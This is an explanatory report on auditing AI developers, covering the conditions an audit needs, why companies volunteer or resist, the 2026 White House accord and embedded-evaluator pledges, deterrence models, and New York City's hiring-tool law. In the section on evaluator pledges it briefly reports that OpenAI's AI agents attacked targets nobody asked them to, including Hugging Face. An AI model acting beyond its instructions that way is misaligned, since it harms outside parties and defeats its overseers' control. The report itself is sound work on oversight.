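# Audits as a Means of Overseeing AI: The Conditions They Need and How Far They Transfer Between Organisations

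## What an AI audit is and the five conditions it depends on

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's AI systems, and of how the organisation builds, tests and runs them, against stated claims or standards. Accountants have long audited company books, and inspectors visit nursing homes. The usual argument for extending the practice to AI starts with developers knowing far more about their models than users or legislators do. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for not relying on the developer's word. Developers may misrepresent what they know, as tobacco companies did for some fifty years about the harm of smoking. They may also miss things, because a large language model can behave in more ways than any one team could explore, and because developers sometimes have reasons not to look closely.

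### Audits, evaluations and inspections

Larkfield, an invented company, trains a large language model and sells access to it. It has told the public that the model will not help anyone break into computer networks, and it has promised one customer, a hospital group, that the model answers patients' questions as well in Spanish as in English.

An evaluation is a test of what a model does or can do. Someone gives Larkfield's model 500 hacking tasks and counts how many it completes. An audit may use that count, but the auditor also has to ask whether the tested version is the one Larkfield sells, whether the public claim is true, and who at Larkfield could have stopped the release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as an evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines "an organization's activities, records, technologies, and claims"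 to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. (They use "evaluation" more loosely, for measuring organisations as well as models. The narrower sense is more useful for telling the two activities apart.)

The comparison with a claim or standard also limits what an audit can find. In *Outsider Oversight*, a survey of audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out that an audit does not always leave room for open-ended questions about a system's wider effects. If Larkfield has made no claim about fraud and no standard covers it, an auditor can pass the company on every point even though its model writes convincing phishing emails. Anderljung and colleagues want outside examiners of the most capable models to look for capabilities nobody has anticipated, and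 suggest that these examiners are closer to scientists than to auditors.

An inspection is an examination by a public authority, usually one with a legal right to enter. Raji and colleagues treat inspections as functionally the same as audits, since public and private examiners look for the same defects. They count US Food and Drug Administration officials as third-party auditors when those officials examine a medical AI tool before it goes on sale. This seems right for most purposes, though an inspector with legal powers depends less on the permission of the organisation being examined.

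Audits also differ by who carries them out. If Larkfield's own safety team checks the hacking safeguard, the audit is first-party. If the hospital group, or a consultant it hires, checks the promise about Spanish, the audit is second-party, because the examiner acts for the other side of a contract. A third-party audit is done by a body that is neither Larkfield nor its customer.

These labels can make an audit sound more independent than it is. If Larkfield picks and pays the outside auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few obligations once the report arrives, Raji and colleagues judge that the audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". Some of the most damaging findings about AI systems have come from journalists and academics who had no agreement with the organisation they were examining, and by convention such work does not count as auditing. NTIA,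 the telecommunications agency within the US Department of Commerce, takes a broader view, in which independent audits range from adversarial ones, done without the audited organisation's help, to cooperative ones with substantial access.

### Who wants the audit

Whether an audit succeeded depends on whom it was for. Brundage and colleagues name users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a reliable check on developers' promises, and propose sending unredacted reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. These readers would want quite different things from the same visit to Larkfield.

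The hospital group wants to know whether the model meets the contract without paying for its own technical investigation. An insurer wants risk data that it can use to price a policy. An honest account of a broken safeguard meets the insurer's needs even if Larkfield never fixes it, because the insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover. Larkfield's board needs bad news early and unsoftened, which a confidential report can provide. A regulator needs findings specific enough to support enforcement, so Raji and colleagues would rather have an auditor ask whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of the Fair Housing Act than whether "there is bias".

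Larkfield's engineers may want an audit too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, includes "supplementation" among the functions of third-party assessment, in which outsiders provide a developer with specialist knowledge or extra capacity during busy periods of testing. The Forum acknowledges that this has less to do with checking safety claims. Such work can be valuable, but it succeeds once the engineers learn something, even if nobody outside the company hears about it.

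The public is the hardest group for an audit to benefit. Many of the people a model affects never chose to use it and will never read an audit report, so they benefit only if there was a real problem and somebody corrected it because of the audit.

### The five conditions as a chain

Suppose Larkfield's model refuses a direct request to break into a network, but complies when a user splits the request into small, innocent-looking steps. For an audit to fix this flaw in the safeguard, five things have to happen.

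1. Participation: Larkfield submits to the audit.
2. Access: the auditor sees what matters. A contract that allows only single questions would miss a fault that appears over a long conversation.
3. Genuine evidence: what the auditor sees is what happens when no auditor is there. Anderljung and colleagues recall that Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them.
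4. Honest reporting: the auditor writes down what it found, and the finding reaches its readers intact.
5. Consequences: someone with the power to get the hole closed acts on the report, and the repair works.

An auditor with full access may still not get genuine evidence, because someone may have altered the model or documents to look better for the audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title.

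The arithmetic of the chain is simple. Write S for "Larkfield submits", A for "the auditor sees what matters", G for "the evidence is genuine", H for "the report is honest" and C for "someone corrects the problem". Given that a real problem exists, the chance that all five happen is

P(S) × P(A | S) × P(G | S, A) × P(H | S, A, G) × P(C | S, A, G, H)

where the upright bar means "given that". P(A | S), for example, is the chance that the auditor sees what matters, given that Larkfield has let the auditor in. Every term also assumes that there is something to find. This matters most for P(S), because the proportion of all companies that accept an audit could be high while the proportion of companies with something to hide that do so is much lower.

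As an illustration, if each of the five terms is 0.8, their product is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. About two in three problems then go uncorrected, even though every term is fairly high. If four terms are 0.95 and one is 0.2, the average is still 0.8, but the single low term reduces the product to about 0.16, half the previous result.

In the uneven chain, improving the weak link helps most. Raising one of the strong links from 0.95 to 1 moves the total only from 0.16 to 0.17, whereas raising the weak one from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles it. The total can't exceed the weakest link, so a company that opens every file to an auditor gains very little safety if nobody acts on the auditor's reports. If all five links were equal, each would have to hold about 98% of the time for audits to correct nine problems in ten.

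The formula leaves out a benefit and a possible harm. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer who expects an independent review may invest in better safeguards beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues warn that badly designed scrutiny can create a false sense of security. If the hospital group drops its own checks because Larkfield has "passed an audit", an audit with a 16% chance of catching the fault may leave patients worse off than no audit.

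### Why the links are not independent

The formula holds whether or not the links influence one another, because each term is already conditional on the earlier ones. It would be wrong to measure each link separately across all companies and multiply the averages.

The links tend to hold most often in the organisations that need auditing least. If half of all problems are in candid companies, where every link holds 95% of the time, and half are in guarded companies, where every link holds 65% of the time, each link averages 0.8. Multiplying the averages gives 0.33 again, but the true share of problems corrected is about 0.44, because audits correct about 77% of the problems in candid companies and about 12% of those in guarded ones. If guarded companies have four in five of the problems, the overall figure drops to about 0.25.

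The conditions also affect one another directly. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that they reviewed the evidence on each design feature separately, although the features may interact. They suggest, for example, that access may matter only when auditors are also independent. An auditor who can see everything but has to avoid offending Larkfield adds little to what Larkfield already knew.

Strengthening one link can weaken another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluators, partly because it cannot stop a company from using future access to influence present findings. Bak-Coleman's invented evaluator fears that anything short of a glowing report will mean no job offer and no second invitation. In that case, Larkfield's willingness to take part, which looks like strength in the first link, weakens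 the fourth. Proposals to embed evaluators inside AI companies raise a similar worry. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, calls that arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because outsiders who share an office and a social life with the staff will find them harder to criticise. Consequences can also weaken earlier links, because the more an adverse finding would harm Larkfield, the less reason it has to volunteer, or to be frank once it has.

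The five conditions are still useful as a checklist, but a reform aimed at one of them needs to be checked against the other four.

### Earlier lists of requirements

Several groups have drawn up lists of what a good audit needs. Most begin at the point where an auditor has already arrived.

Raji and colleagues sort audit systems by five design features: how a scheme identifies its targets and sets the scope; the auditor's independence; the auditor's privileges, such as access and legal protection; professional standards; and what has to happen after the audit. This list comes closest to covering the full chain of conditions. It includes consequences as a separate feature, and it addresses participation by comparing schemes that cover every organisation in a field with schemes that respond to complaints or signs of risk. Genuine evidence is not a separate feature, although the discussion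 of access covers unannounced inspections and managers who screen information before auditors see it.

Anderljung and colleagues call their framework ASPIRE, for access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Four of the six (access, searching attitude, resources and expertise) mostly concern whether an auditor can find the problem. Proportionality concerns how much scrutiny a model gets. Participation is not among the six, although the policy recommendations include compulsory access for qualified outsiders. Consequences appear only as "post-scrutiny actions", one of four items under independence, and that item mainly concerns whether a developer can stop the results from reaching people who could use them. An audit could therefore meet all six requirements, and its report could be widely read, without anyone acting on the findings.

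The AI Evaluator Forum's more recent *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out a similar list of five conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies: independence, a range of viewpoints, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of highly privileged staff.

| Condition | Raji and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum |
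|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Yes, through the choice of targets | Only in the policy recommendations | Urges companies to agree |
| Access | Yes | Yes, the main emphasis | Yes |
| Genuine evidence | Partly, under access | Partly, under searching attitude | Partly, through private talks with staff |
| Honest reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main emphasis |
| Consequences | Yes | One item under independence | Findings reach the board and the public; no duty to act |

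*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, also lists factors that effective third-party assessment requires, eight in all, from the perspective of policy design. It opens by warning that a poorly built system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The first two are failures of the second link, since an auditor with the wrong scope never sees what matters. The third can follow from a failure at any link in the chain, because a company can still use the flawed audit as a shield. The Center's example is a 2021 New York City law that made audits of AI hiring tools compulsory, but whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

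### The position in December 2026

So far, outside audits of the leading AI developers are mostly promises. Six companies have told the White House that they will each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no binding deadline for the auditors to finish. States are beginning to make audits compulsory, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers their recent laws alongside federal bills and industry schemes. There is still no agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko noted in September. AEF-1 has some early adopters and at least one determined critic, Bak-Coleman. In the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI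 Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they have selected.

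## When an organisation wants to be audited

People often assume that a well-run organisation will want an audit, and economists worked out a serious argument for this in 1981. If customers and investors treat silence as bad news, a company with nothing to hide gains by letting an auditor in, and even one with faults to hide may lose more by refusing than by admitting them. In the autumn of 2026 several AI companies promised to let outsiders examine them although no federal law required it, so there is now some conduct to compare with the theory.

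### The unravelling argument

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked what a seller who knows a product's quality will tell buyers. The seller may stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check whatever the seller says. Under these conditions, the seller tells buyers everything.

Suppose five AI developers have each tested how well their model resists misuse, and their scores out of 100 are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Buyers know the five scores but not which developer has which. They pay each developer an amount equal to the score they expect it to have.

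1. If all five stay silent, buyers expect the average and pay everyone 50.
2. The developer with 90 does better by publishing, so it publishes.
3. Buyers now know that the best score is not among the silent four, whose average is 40. The developer with 70 publishes.
4. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes.
5. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and buyers can work out its score.

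These rounds don't have to happen one after another. Buyers who can follow the reasoning will assume the worst of any silent developer from the start, so every developer except the worst publishes at once. Economists call this unravelling because, in the round-by-round version, the best developers leave the silent group first.

Audits matter here because real developers can lie or exaggerate. A developer's own announcement that its model scored 90 is weak evidence, but buyers can rely on a report from a trustworthy outsider. If the argument held in full, governments could punish false statements and would not need to make audits compulsory, because customers would be suspicious of any developer that went without one.

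### What a clean report is worth

Customers are the closest match to the buyers in the argument. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that executives choosing between AI vendors need to know who assessed a system, which safeguards the assessor examined and what the assessor left out. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and so benefits from demand for them, but the point applies to any buyer without the staff to test a model. Insurers can also reward a clean report with a lower premium.

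Investors have a similar problem, which is worst just before a company first sells shares to the public. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was preparing for such a sale in September 2026 and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Anyone who buys those shares also takes on the risk of a safety scandal that only insiders can foresee.

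Companies also compete for staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market pressure pushes the others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a practice of this kind, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. This is unravelling, with the pressure coming from engineers instead of buyers. Amodei has an interest in this account, however, and gives no figures to support it.

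The last motive is political. A company may accept a mild check now to avoid a stricter one later. When six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, the administration was already considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. At the same event, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Companies would have reason to want that confidence with or without a new law.

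### Where the argument breaks down

All five developers in the example had a score, and buyers knew it. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens when some sellers have no evidence and outsiders can't tell which ones. Suppose 100 developers have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only 75 of them, chosen at random, have run the test. A silent developer may now have no score to disclose, so unravelling stops when buyers expect a score of about 33 from a silent developer. At that point, the 25 tested developers with scores below 33 stay silent, as do the 25 that never ran the test. The tested group averages about 17 and the untested group 50, so the average across both is about 33, and no developer withholding a score would gain by disclosing it. If 96 of the 100 had run the test, the cut-off would fall to about 17.

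This suggests a fairly easy remedy. If developers had to disclose which tests they had run, though not the results, withholding the results would look suspicious again.

Dye's untested sellers don't choose to lack evidence, but a company can decide not to look for it. If the company can publish good results and hide bad ones, it has little reason to avoid a cheap test. Legal exposure gives it one. Suppose an auditor tells Larkfield, the invented developer, in March that its model will help with a break-in if the user splits the request into small steps. In June someone uses this trick against the hospital group. The hospital's lawyers can ask a court to make Larkfield hand over the auditor's report, which would show that Larkfield knew about the fault. Without an audit, Larkfield could have pleaded ignorance. The report also gave Larkfield three months to repair the fault, but a lawyer advising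 the company before the audit can't be sure that the engineers will repair everything an auditor finds.

An audit also takes time that rivals can use. Engineers may spend weeks answering an auditor's questions instead of building the next model, and a release may have to wait. Even a modest burden stops the unravelling before it reaches the lowest-scoring developers. If publishing is equivalent to losing 10 points, a developer with a score of 15 would be left with only 5. It does better to stay silent with everyone below 20, because that group's average is 10.

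Secrecy has legitimate uses as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but a company hiding a bad result could also give them.

The auditor may not want full disclosure either. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier without competitors can earn more by revealing very little. In the example of 100 developers with scores from 0 to 100, a certifier that publishes exact scores and charges everyone the same fee earns the most by charging 25. Only the top half will pay that, so it collects 1,250. If it instead gives everyone who pays the same certificate, with no score, buyers may assume that a developer without one is worth nothing and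 that a developer with one is worth the average, 50. Every developer will then pay almost 50, and the certifier collects nearly 5,000. Buyers learn nothing, because all 100 developers hold the certificate. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can restore full disclosure. Even so, high participation in a certification scheme is weak evidence that the scheme reveals anything.

### A model of the decision to submit

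The unravelling argument is about companies that already know their results. An organisation that is thinking about an audit usually doesn't know what the auditor will find, so it is closer to placing a bet. Let q be the organisation's own estimate of the chance of an adverse finding. Let B be the gain from a clean report, L the loss from an adverse one, C the cost of the audit and F the penalty for refusing, whether that penalty is a fine, a lost contract or a bad headline. The organisation submits if

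(1 − q)B − qL − C > −F

which rearranges to

q < (B − C + F) / (B + L).

Suppose B is 10, L is 50 and C is 2. A bad report hurts five times as much as a good one helps, which seems reasonable for a company that already has customers and a good reputation. The organisation submits only if q is below (8 + F)/60. With no penalty for refusing, this threshold is about 13%, so an organisation that sees a 20% chance of a bad report refuses the audit, even though it is probably sound.

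The table applies this to 100 organisations whose chances of an adverse finding range evenly from 0 to 100%. If all of them submitted to an audit, about 50 would receive an adverse finding.

| Situation | Submits if q is below | Organisations that submit | Adverse findings that reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for refusing (F = 0) | 13% | 13 | 1 |
| Penalty of 20 | 47% | 47 | 11 |
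| Penalty of 52 | 100% | 100 | 50 |
| No penalty, but a veto on publication (L = 0) | 80% | 80 | 0 |

In the first row, 13% of organisations take part, but the audits reveal only about 2% of the problems, because the organisations with problems mostly stay away. With a penalty of 20, participation more than triples and the number of published problems rises about twelvefold. The number of volunteers is therefore a poor measure of how well a voluntary scheme works.

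The veto would tempt anyone who wants a scheme to look popular, because if the organisation can suppress a bad report, L falls to zero and the threshold rises to 80%. Auditors would then find about 32 problems in private, and the organisations might well fix some of them. Outsiders would see only the 48 clean reports, so they would never learn what the problems were or how serious they were.

However, a reader who understood the scheme would notice that nearly every silent organisation has a problem, and would treat silence as a sign of one. The organisation would then suffer the loss that the veto had removed. A veto protects the organisation only while its silence could have another cause, such as an unfinished audit or a trade secret.

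A share sale raises both the value of a clean report and the damage from a bad one, so if B and L both double, the threshold moves only from 13% to 15%. If the audit gives rivals a lead, so that C rises from 2 to 8, the threshold falls from 13% to about 3%. If the organisation wants to find its own faults, and learning of one is worth 40 to it, the net loss from an adverse finding drops from 50 to 10 and the threshold rises to 40%. A sincere wish to be audited would look like this last case, in which the organisation accepts the risk of embarrassment because it values the information.

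### The White House accord

The White House released its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it.

The six do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both build AI models, or any Chinese developer. On the unravelling argument their absence should count against them, but that conclusion is hard to draw here because a company may have refused, wanted different terms or never been asked by the White House. Microsoft is also an awkward case because a post by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those the AI Evaluator Forum cited in its September letter, which welcomed calls from AI companies for embedded evaluators.

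The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). According to Stan, each company has to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it has to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aims" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

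Oddly, the auditor arrives a month before the deadline for the standards, which each company writes for itself. Until then, the auditor may have little to compare the company's conduct with except its earlier promises. The accord also leaves open who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. As Desai observes, two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. The timetable also sets no date for finishing the audit, so a company with bad results can say for a long time that the work is still going on.

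In the model, signing was a very easy decision. A company that has only agreed to hire somebody faces no adverse report yet, so L is close to zero. Refusing meant publicly snubbing the White House while officials were weighing a binding rule. If L is zero and F is as little as 2, the threshold is (8 + 2)/10, or 100%, and even a company that is almost certain to fail an audit will sign. So the six signatures are very weak evidence of how the companies expect their audits to go.

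Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 AI companies on eight voluntary commitments of this kind, which the companies had made to the White House in 2023. The scores varied widely, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score too low. But disclosure is a large part of the purpose of an audit. It is reasonable to expect a similar spread this time, with some signatories hiring serious auditors and others doing the minimum.

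### The pledges to admit evaluators

Anthropic had gone further before the accord existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Amodei wanted more caution because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

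Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access on 12 September, in response to Anthropic's pledge. Within a week the AI Evaluator Forum could also cite posts by Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The sequence resembles unravelling, in that one company moved and its rivals spoke up once their silence became awkward, but the companies were disclosing intentions, which any company can announce. In the theory, a company discloses evidence that others can check, and a weak company can't imitate a strong one.

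The differences between the companies appeared when evaluators arrived. By 15 October Anthropic had let in a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and given it nearly the same access as its own staff. METR is free to publish what its risk assessments find. A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its four assessors. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the narrow access fell far short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

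The first part of that reply is fair. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. But Altman had made a specific promise, and OpenAI could have kept it without industry standards.

OpenAI also supported legally required audits. On 15 September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had previously supported state AI laws, but never a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Amodei followed in November with an outline for legislation that includes both auditing and embedded evaluators.

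Support for a mandate is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than a signature on the accord, because a company that dreads audits would not normally ask for a law that takes away its right to refuse them. The evidence is still limited, since OpenAI endorsed only parts of the bill, a statement to lawmakers does not bind the company, and a company may back a tolerable bill to avoid a worse one.

### Sincere demand or strategic positioning

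On a generous reading, these companies let evaluators in voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the fact that OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable investigations "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". Anthropic was also cooperating with METR before the September pledge, and METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Neither company has taken the full veto that would make an audit painless. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work.

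In November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and according to NPR it led to calls for new regulation. A company that cared only about its image might have regretted inviting it. But the report also supported what Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had said in September, that AI was accelerating AI development at Anthropic and elsewhere. The same finding can alarm a regulator and attract an investor. The unravelling argument doesn't account for this, because it depends on everyone agreeing which results are good.

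The suspicious reading starts from the timing of the pledges, which came after the attack on Hugging Face had shaken public trust, when silence would have been unusually damaging. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and stresses that the company calling for restraint was ahead commercially and about to sell shares. Anthropic also asked governments to require its rivals to take the same step, which would make them share the burden of a decision it had already made.

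A cynical company could make that last request to burden its competitors. A sincere company could also make it, out of worry that careless rivals will get ahead while it waits for evaluators to finish. A requirement that applies to every company removes that worry.

OpenAI's narrower programme fits the suspicious reading better. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. If this becomes the usual practice, the accord will have given companies a lower standard to meet, which all six can claim to have met by the end of December. Mowshowitz allows that the pilot may instead lead to the access Altman promised.

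Both companies probably have both motives, in different proportions, and the evidence for sincerity is a little stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The proportions matter because strategic motives can disappear. A company can hold its first share sale only once, the threat of legislation can fade after an election, and public anger about one incident rarely lasts for years. In the model, these changes reduce B and F, and organisations with a middling chance of bad news then drop out unless they place enough value on knowing their own faults.

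So far none of the six has had to choose between keeping its evaluators and getting something it badly wanted. A better test will come when an evaluator publishes a finding that loses one of them a large customer or delays a major release, and the company must decide whether to invite the same evaluator back.

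## Auditing an organisation that does not want it

A legal duty to submit to audits removes the company's choice. In the model of the decision to submit, organisations that expect a bad report refuse audits unless refusing would harm them enough, and a law can set a penalty for refusing. A law can also make a missing report more informative. If every large developer has to publish an audit report each year, a developer without one can't blame a slow negotiation or a lack of interest.

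However, a duty to be audited directly changes only which organisations take part. It brings in organisations that did not want an auditor, and they will probably help the auditor less than volunteers do. A legislature that makes a successful voluntary scheme compulsory should therefore expect the average audit to go less smoothly, even if the scheme as a whole uncovers more problems.

### What an unwilling organisation can still do

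Suppose a state requires an annual audit of any AI system that "plays a substantial part" in patient care. Larkfield, whose model answers patients' questions for the hospital group, would rather not be audited. It can resist in several ways without refusing outright.

Larkfield can declare itself out of scope by having its lawyers write a memo saying that the model gives only general information and that nurses make every decision about care. To check this, an outsider would have to watch the nurses at work.

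If Larkfield has to accept that the law applies, it can narrow the question. It can ask the auditor to confirm that the company tests the model in Spanish, which is true, rather than to check whether the Spanish answers are as good as the English ones.

The organisation can also delay the audit. Larkfield hires an auditor in January, argues about confidentiality until June, and then says it has replaced the model the auditor was going to examine.

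Or Larkfield can comply only on paper. It sets up a safety committee that meets four times a year and keeps careful minutes. The auditor confirms all of this, but the committee has never stopped a release.

Organisations can also seek a narrower or later duty while lawmakers are still writing the law. New York City's law on hiring tools at first covered most such tools, but drafters changed its scope at a late stage, according to SHRM, a professional body for human resources staff. In Illinois, lawmakers delayed some duties in a frontier AI law, including the audit, from 2027 to 2028, according to the local news report *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. But other Illinois amendments, which answered concerns from Anthropic and the state's emergency agency among others, clarified who is qualified to carry out an audit and what it should include, which probably made the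 law stronger.

### The deterrence condition

How hard an organisation resists depends partly on what resistance costs. The usual way of working this out goes back to a 1968 paper on crime and punishment by the economist Gary Becker. Let G be what an organisation gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that an auditor comes, d the chance that the auditor detects the violation, and F the penalty. Compliance pays if

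p × d × F ≥ G.

Suppose Larkfield can save $1 million by skipping safety tests that the law requires. Auditors visit one company in ten each year, and an auditor who visits has an even chance of noticing the missing tests. Larkfield's chance of getting caught is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, so the penalty must exceed $20 million to make running the tests the better choice. If the penalty is $5 million, skipping them has an expected cost of $250,000, and Larkfield gains $750,000 on average.

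The example assumes that Larkfield cares only about its average financial result, knows both probabilities, and keeps the $1 million even if an auditor catches it. It also assumes that a court imposes the full penalty every time, that Larkfield can pay, and that getting caught does no other damage. The answer changes with the assumptions:

- If the court also takes back the $1 million, an additional penalty of $19 million is enough.
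- If only half of the detected violations lead to a penalty, it has to be $40 million.
- If Larkfield is worth only $8 million, it can't pay a larger fine, so the chance of getting caught has to rise to one in eight.
- If Larkfield would lose the hospital group's business over a scandal, it may comply without any fine at all.

A law that requires an audit of every company every year raises p from 0.1 to 1, and the necessary penalty falls from $20 million to $2 million. A legislature reluctant to set very large fines can therefore get the same deterrence from more audits, although the additional audits cost money.

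The condition also applies to the duty to be audited. For a company thinking of skipping a compulsory audit, G is the cost of the audit plus the harm the company expects from a bad report, and detection depends on whether anyone can tell that an audit is missing. New York City's law failed mainly because missing audits were hard to detect.

### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The best-known experiment on audits that nobody could refuse took place in rural Java. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) covered 608 villages that were about to build roads with grants from a national development programme. The central government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose some villages to be told, after they had won the grants but before building started, that the agency would certainly audit their project.

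To measure theft, Olken needed a cost estimate that village officials could not control. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate each road's cost, compared it with what the village claimed to have spent, and counted the difference as missing spending.

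In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, roughly 28% of spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about eight percentage points, or a little under a third. Olken also invited more villagers to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, but this had little effect on average.

Most of the theft continued even when the chance of an audit rose 25-fold, probably because the other two factors in the deterrence condition were low. The auditors found fault with most villages, but mainly over procedure, such as missing receipts, which is a weak basis for a prosecution. In villages that expected an audit, officials also adapted by giving more of the project jobs to their relatives, a favour that the auditors were less likely to penalise.

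In this experiment, the government paid for the roads and its own agency audited them, and a village that had accepted the grant could not opt out. Auditors read their findings aloud at a public village meeting, so officials had to face their neighbours even when no prosecutor pursued the case. The road was also hard to hide. Olken's result is strong evidence that an audit can reduce wrongdoing in an organisation that did not ask for it, but weaker evidence that audits work under the arrangement in most AI laws, where a company hires a private auditor to examine systems that outsiders can't see.

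### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces it. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but according to DCWP, enforcement began only on 5 July, after two rounds of rule-making.

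An independent auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. This is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and justifies a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, though discrimination laws still apply to the employer.

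The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer that gives equal weight to an interview therefore doesn't need an audit, even if another employer using identical software does. Each employer judges for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

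For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates in the autumn of 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice, including only 11 that had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, the students found 14 audit reports, or about 5%.

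The 95% of employers with no published report were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its report. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell a violation from an exemption. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the findings are less informative about warehouses and restaurants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

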